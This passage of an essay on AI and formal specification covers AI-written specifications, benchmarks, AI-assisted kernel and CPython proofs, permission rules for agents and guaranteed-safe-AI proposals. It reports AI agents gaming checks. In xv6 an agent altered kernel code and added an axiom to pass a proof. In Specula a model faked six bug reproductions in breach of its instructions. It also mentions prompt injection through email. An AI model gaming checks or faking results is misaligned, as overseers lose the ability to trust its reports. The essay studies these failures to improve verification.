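With the two formulas for the red light, such a program could show the user the sequence on, off, on. Most people would reject it immediately, which would eliminate the wrong formula. This is promising because judging one sequence is much easier than imagining all of them. The method assumes the user already knows what the system should do, but a team inventing a specification may not have decided. A well-chosen question could at least prompt them to decide. But the program's questions can't cover anything that none of its candidate formulas mentions.

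### Grading specifications of small programs

AI models can now write specifications. Two benchmarks for small programs in Lean check whether a model's specification is right by comparing it with one that people wrote.

In *CLEVER* (2025), a model reads an English description of one of 161 programming exercises and writes a specification, which it must then prove equivalent to a hidden reference. *VERINA* (2025) also starts with an attempted proof, but uses tests if that fails. The earlier sorting specification that was too weak would fail a negative test because it accepts a wrong answer such as 5, 5, 5, and the one that was too strong would fail a positive test because it rejects the right answer. When tests are used, the result depends on which wrong answers they include.

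*CLEVER*'s proof is the stricter check only if the reference specification is right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents do the whole benchmark and examined the disagreements. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and *CLEVER*'s authors reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

Fifteen of the 80 confused "if" with "and". For example, someone might mean "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" but write "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest element". If the list is empty, the second version is false whatever the program does, so no program can satisfy it. Such specifications also expose a flaw in *CLEVER*'s test for equivalence, which checks whether the same programs satisfy both specifications. Any two impossible specifications therefore count as equivalent, even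 if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

The scores depend heavily on who judges. Sosso and colleagues report these results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting an exercise if any of up to three rounds of attempts succeeded:

| | All 161 exercises | The 80 with sound references |
|---|---|---|
| Agent judged its specification a reasonable reading | 159 | 78 |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 67 | 65 |

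The first row is partly self-assessment, although the researchers inspected Claude's work and found its arguments reliable. The second row uses too strict a measure, because a description can have more than one reasonable reading. Many mismatches concerned edge cases in the description, such as whether a function must do anything in particular with an empty list. When the researchers asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 of the exercises, it produced 290, and only 15 matched a reference.

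Comparing two specifications exposed most of the flawed reference specifications. Proving programs correct against the references exposed only about half. For most of the others, the agents produced a program that met the flawed specification, especially when the flaw made the specification weaker. These results support the earlier point that verification rarely exposes a specification that demands too little.

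A project without a reference could still use the comparison. Two people or two AI models could write specifications separately, try to prove them equivalent, and investigate any failure. The audit gives some reason to think this would work. Its final list of flawed entries came from Claude's runs, and at least one of two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, identified a fault in the reference for 95% of those entries. But models trained on similar text may also misread a description in the same way.

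### Modelling real systems

A real system rarely has one correct model to compare with, because people can describe it in more or less detail. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, therefore used no reference models. They gave AI models the code of eleven pieces of real software and asked for TLA+ models of them. Each model goes through four checks:

1. Its syntax is valid.
2. TLC can run it without errors.
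3. It allows the steps in recorded runs of the real code.
4. It satisfies invariants that people wrote for that system.

The simplest example is a spinlock, which one thread can hold while the others keep trying. Suppose a recording shows thread 1 taking the lock, thread 2 trying and failing, thread 1 releasing the lock and thread 2 taking it. A model that never lets a thread take the lock can't reproduce this recording, even though it satisfies the invariant that at most one thread holds the lock. If the model instead lets any thread take the lock at any time, it can reproduce every recording but breaks the invariant. The last two checks therefore catch opposite mistakes, but only for recorded behaviour and listed properties.

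*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker standard, counting a specification as semantically correct if TLC ran it successfully. Under the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts met that standard. The models tested were mostly older or smaller open-weight ones. They struggled to write working TLA+, and the success rate doesn't measure how many of the working specifications described the right system.

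In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on every check for the spinlock, but only 8% on the recorded runs for the much larger Raft code in Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the benchmark's builders reported that leading models wrote nearly perfect syntax but averaged about 46% on recorded runs and 41% on invariants.

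Many of the mistakes came from modeling the textbook protocol instead of the actual system. In ZooKeeper's leader elections, for example, a server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. If server 2 votes for server 1 and then, in the next round, for server 3, the real code replaces the first vote with the second. Claude Sonnet's model kept both, so it could count votes that had been replaced. Keeping all the votes is a common pattern in textbooks, so a reader who knew the protocol might well have approved the model, whereas checking it against a recorded run exposes the error at once.

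Agents do much better when they can test and repair their work. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, built a system that does this repeatedly, and scored it with the *SysMoBench* checks on five other programs, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| | Runs without errors | Follows recorded runs | Satisfies invariants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 79% | 70% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Code with standard TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
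| Specula | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Several people helped build both the benchmark and Specula, and they wrote the invariants for this comparison by hand. But the checks are automatic, and the improvement is large.

An agent repairing a model can also make it fit a recorded run by adding incorrect behaviour. While modelling the database Kudu, the agent did this by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then matched the recording, but it also let a delayed message delete data that the system had already committed. TLC caught the error because it violated the invariant that two servers never disagree about committed data. The correct repair overwrites the log only where it conflicts with the message.

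### When the model also writes the invariants

The Kudu error was found because there was a sound invariant to check against. *SysMoBench* can't grade invariants because people have to supply them. When Specula searches for bugs, its agents also write the invariants and must cite evidence for each one. They cite the code or its comments for about 87% of the invariants and documentation or other literature for 20%, so most of the invariants are based at least partly on the code they are meant to check.

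MongoDB shows why this can be reasonable. The Raft protocol requires committed data to be in durable storage, but MongoDB can be set to report data as committed once most servers have it in memory. The agent found in the project's history that the developers had chosen this behavior to make writes faster, so it adopted the weaker rule. If the history had recorded a mistake instead of a decision, the agent would have needed other evidence to tell the difference.

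Cheng and colleagues report that the agents revised invariants for 36 of the 48 systems they examined with Specula. For SONiC, a network operating system, an agent first wrote an invariant that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway hands over to the other, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant right.

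Specula also tries to reproduce each violation in the real software, which helps to separate bugs from bad invariants. It found 249 bugs, either this way or while studying the code. The team had reported 89 of them to developers, who had confirmed 68. That is good evidence that many of the invariants describe what developers want. But the check fails if the agent fakes a reproduction. When the team used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent faked six by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

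The Specula team acknowledges that its agents may miss some properties a system should have, and when an invariant is missing, the agents have no violation of it to reproduce.

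## What the record implies for AI

AI agents now write proofs about whole programs, at a small fraction of what such proofs used to cost. People also want specifications for limiting what an AI agent may do with its tools and for guaranteeing how a trained model will behave. The history of projects that wrote their own specifications is encouraging for software and for limits on agents, but much less so for trained models.

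### Software that AI writes or proves

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, with the help of Claude agents. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, whereas the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. At 6,657 lines, xv6 is somewhat smaller than seL4, but its proof covers multiple processors, a file system, start-up code and power failures. The xv6 proof does not cover liveness or secrecy.

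The top-level specification describes only what appears on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as an out-of-memory error. Anyone who has used Unix can judge whether that is right without reading about page tables. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the specification, so the researchers also ran xv6 to confirm that it prints. If the user overwrites the shell program with junk, the theorem no longer covers the output, although the kernel still protects itself.

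Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Without this help, the agents described file operations in terms of raw disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable. A bug elsewhere in xv6 made a claim about allocating files impossible to prove. An agent trying to prove it changed the kernel's code in one attempt and added an axiom in another, and the researchers caught both changes.

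Proofs that took little effort also gave them a new way to check a draft specification. They would ask an agent to prove it, expecting the attempt to fail, and then look at where it failed. The seL4 team also learned from failed proofs, but each attempt took far more work.

Anthropic and a company called Theorem used developers' existing fuzz tests as specifications for the 123 open-source libraries they verified in October 2026. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The team's software turned 239 of these tests into theorems, each stating that the compiled test does not crash on any input under 64 MB. Claude then wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this took a few weeks.

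A theorem like this covers only what the test does. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small library for reading a data stream. The library's test opens a stream, reads once and closes it, which never causes a crash. But the library limits each read to the size of the whole stream instead of the amount left. If a stream contains 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

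Lim and colleagues propose tests that can make any legal sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. An agent works out which sequences are legal from the code and documentation, and the researchers check the result by hand. If the developers never decided whether a sequence is legal, the agent and the researchers still have to invent that part of the specification.

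In Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Claude agents wrote the specification as well. Python has a manual but no precise definition, so in practice its main interpreter, CPython, defines the language. The agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, compared each copy with the real Python on at least 50,000 inputs, and proved theorems about it.

At first the agents had to prove at least one thing about every function. A separate review found that fewer than half of the functions it checked were acceptable, although all the proofs were correct. One kind of uninformative theorem was that any number a function returns is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. Reviewing agents now check whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorems, much as IronFleet's auditors did when they damaged its code on purpose. By November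 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review and the project had produced 418 bug reports.

Andrews and Zhang also test the accepted theorems against real Python, and have found several that were true of the copy but false of the original. For example, the copy of one function assumed that requests for memory always succeed. Anthropic's team made a similar comparison for a new interpreter that covers part of Python. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the interpreter agreed with CPython on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

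A published standard doesn't remove the need for such checks. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, but some defects remained despite the proofs. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a step that derives encryption keys had something in the wrong order. The project relied on weaker methods to catch them: known test cases, data exchange with other programs, and human review of the specifications.

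### Whether specification becomes the main human task

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that as AI automates proof, the hard part will become defining the specification. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, goes further and expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline". He suggests that people and AI write a slow but obviously correct program together. AI can then write a fast version and prove the two equivalent, as AWS did by hand for wildcards.

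There is good evidence that proof is taking less human work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an ordinary coding agent that tried to prove whole lemmas unattended. In the seL4 kernel project, the Haskell prototype, where most of the design happened, took about four times as much work as the abstract specification and the C code combined. This suggests that if proof took no human work, people would spend most of their remaining time deciding what the kernel should do, and much less writing the formal description of it.

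These figures also complicate de Moura's claim that a specification is easier to write than an optimised implementation. The abstract specification took twice as long to write as the C code, although the C programmers worked quickly because they had the prototype to follow.

A specification can be useful long before it is complete, provided that people know what it leaves out. The seL4 team kept correcting their specification during the proofs, and the xv6 project found 11 kernel bugs with a top-level specification that covers only a few commands. *The Specification Spectrum* objects that someone must write a flawless and comprehensive specification before a system can be proved completely correct, which is a fair objection to promises of complete correctness.

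Another objection is that AI will write the specifications too. Kleppmann considers mistranslation between English and formal language a manageable risk. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are less confident. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the question, but they cite specific failures. One program had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable.

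An agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics reportedly compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the gap matters because a machine can check whether a translation compiles, not whether it is faithful. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" holds when the statement is fixed and the checker is sound, but an agent that can edit the statement, the assumptions or the code has other ways to succeed.

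One remedy is to give agents an honest way to report a bad specification. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 programs, lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy. This option exposed mistakes during the benchmark's preparation. It helps with specifications that demand too much. For those that demand too little, it is more useful to ask, as CPython's reviewers do, what broken program would pass.

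AI will probably write much of the specification, so people's main task may be to choose between behaviours that an agent has found and explained. De Moura points out that specifications for things like medical devices and voting systems involve values as well as logic. Someone with the appropriate authority still has to make those choices.

### Why the proofs of famous conjectures are different

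AI systems also proved many mathematical theorems in 2026, including some that had been open problems for decades. Mathematicians had usually agreed on the statements long before, so the AI did not have to decide what was worth proving. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the agreed one.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation lets a, b and c all be zero. The translated statement is then false, so nobody could prove it.

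The most worrying mistakes in software specifications make the proof easier, but a famous theorem often leaves little room for such mistakes. Lean's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, more than the whole abstract specification of seL4. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them. The post considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because a mistake in a definition would probably add or remove a group and make the classification false.

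Mathematicians can also see when a formal proof covers less than it should, by comparing it with the paper. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the Lean code proves a corollary from the paper instead of the full result. The builders of a new kernel have no such paper to check against, so AI's success in mathematics is strong evidence that it can prove things but only weak evidence that it can choose the right specification.

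### Rules for what an agent may do

An AI agent acts by calling tools, for example to send an email or issue a refund. A company can check each call before it takes effect. AWS offers this in AgentCore, its service for running agents, with rules written in Cedar. Here is an invented rule for a customer-service agent:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
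)
when { context.amount <= 100 };
```

If this is the only rule, the engine will refuse a refund of $101, whether the agent misread a complaint or obeyed instructions an attacker hid in an email. Cedar's proofs apply to every request, so nobody has to understand the AI model to rely on the refusal. The seL4 integrity theorem similarly limited what an unverified Linux router could do.

The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through the check and each request describes its payment correctly. If a refund covers three items but the request contains only the price of the first, the engine decides correctly, but for the wrong amount. AWS's engine had a similar problem when requests to copy a snapshot didn't identify the original.

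Even if both conditions are met, the rule limits the agent's actions but not the harm they can cause. The agent could send a fraudster 50 refunds of $100 each, or $5,000 in total. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the company would have to include the day's total in the request and add a limit on it to prevent this. The agent could still pay the wrong customer, and no permission rule can make it pay a customer who deserves a refund.

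The xv6 project has a verified example of the same distinction. The researchers added a sandbox that runs any program but blocks system calls such as those that open or delete files. The theorem guarantees that the program can't change any file except those it was given access to at startup. But the program can still write to the console, so it could print a fake shell prompt and trick the user into typing a secret. The theorem therefore allows any output until the next restart.

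Rules work best where the action itself is the harm, such as deleting a database or exceeding a budget, and poorly where the harm depends on meaning. A rule can restrict who receives an agent's emails, but the engine can't check whether an email is misleading. Another AI model could judge the email and pass the result to Cedar, but the guarantee would then be only as good as that model's judgement.

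### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about the effects of an AI system as well as its individual actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

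Take an insulin pump controlled by AI. The world model would predict how a dose changes the patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. The verifier would then try to prove that

P(blood sugar falls too low, according to the model) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. The patient's actual risk also depends on δ, the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters:

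P(blood sugar falls too low) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million but there is a 1% chance (δ) that the model is seriously wrong, perhaps because it ignores exercise, the calculation guarantees only that the risk is no more than about 1%. A better proof would reduce ε but not δ, which only better knowledge of patients can reduce.

Verifying an AI model directly is very hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small model has a few billion of them. One alternative is to check each proposed action or plan before carrying it out.

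Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. It originally planned to create languages for writing world models and specifications, AI to help write these and the proofs, and demonstrations in fields such as energy. The intended product was a "gatekeeper" that would approve another AI system's actions only if it could show that they were safe enough. Fields such as energy are sensible places to start because engineers already have equations and simulators for them. No comparable guarantee exists yet for a general-purpose AI model acting in the open world.

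The xv6 proof shows how much work even a simple world model needs. Its theorem depends on a formal model of a computer with RISC-V processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested this model against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Even so, they found a bug in the part that came from RISC-V International, which is responsible for the processor's standard. Patients and economies would probably be harder to model because, unlike processors, they aren't designed to follow written rules.

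### Does history favour the proposal?

Supporters can point out that the builders of seL4 and ShardStore invented useful specifications and corrected them as mistakes appeared, without having to describe everything people wanted. The seL4 integrity policy, for instance, doesn't cover whether a program is useful. A safety specification for AI could likewise describe a few unacceptable outcomes without specifying the rest. AI can also now help with the proofs.

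Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this success won't carry over to the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and biology and other complex sciences have no complete set of rules to write down. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to derive strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most.

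The seL4 comparison shows why this objection is serious. The unverified Linux router could affect the rest of the device only through memory and messages that the kernel controlled, but an AI system that talks to people can affect the world through anything they do afterwards. Suppose an AI system controls a machine that makes DNA. The interface is small, because each order is a sequence of letters. Whether a sequence is dangerous, however, depends on what it does in a living body, which nobody can describe in a few hundred lines.

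One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of detailed, just as the seL4 proofs allow for malicious user programs without predicting what they will do. For the pump, engineers could set a maximum dose that is safe for any patient in any likely condition. The proof would then need much less physiology, but some patients would get too little insulin. For the DNA machine, a cautious rule might allow only sequences from an approved list, which would prevent much legitimate research.

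Supporters also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safe backup if events depart from the world model. This works if the monitor detects the departure in time and a safe backup exists. A pump can sound an alarm and return to a fixed dose, but an AI system cannot take back instructions for making a weapon once it has published them.

These replies are convincing for devices with a limited job and well-understood physics. They don't answer Dickson for a general-purpose assistant, because a specification strict enough to prevent harm through other people's choices would also prohibit most of what makes the assistant useful.

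### The conditions that earlier projects enjoyed

Four conditions helped the earlier projects, though few projects had all four. The table shows how far each condition holds for the uses of AI discussed above.

| Condition | Software written or proved by AI | Permission rules for agents | Effects of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | Usually | Yes, if every action goes through the check | Only for devices with a limited job |
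| Freedom to redesign | Yes for new software, little for CPython | Yes, since owners can remove or restrict a tool | People can change the model, but not the world around it |
| Running system or expert to compare with | Often | Records of what human staff were allowed to do | Simulators and experts in some fields |
| Users who would notice errors | Yes for crashes and wrong answers, not for leaks | Yes for wrong refusals, rarely for excess permission | Yes for frequent, visible mistakes |

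Earlier teams that lacked one advantage could often rely on another. The seL4 team had no old system to match, but could change the kernel when it was hard to specify. Although AWS could not change its customers' access decisions, it could compare its new engine with the old one. Software written by AI usually has at least one of these advantages. The riskiest case is probably a new program for a new purpose, where the same AI model writes the code, the specification and the review.

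Companies that write permission rules are unusually free to redesign the tools those rules govern. If nobody can state a safe rule for a refund tool, the company can replace it with one that only drafts refunds for a person to approve. However, excess permissions are harder to notice than missing ones. A customer will complain if the agent can't issue a refund, but nobody will complain that it can read files it never opens. Companies therefore have to search for excess permissions deliberately, for example by having a solver list everything the rules allow.

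The effects of a general-purpose model fail most of these tests. The lack of users who would notice errors matters most for catastrophic harm. AWS's shadow tests exposed mistakes in its new access engine before they could affect anyone, but no one can test a specification of what makes a pandemic impossible by trying it out repeatedly. People can use simulations and study near misses, but a simulation will miss any danger its designers didn't think to include.
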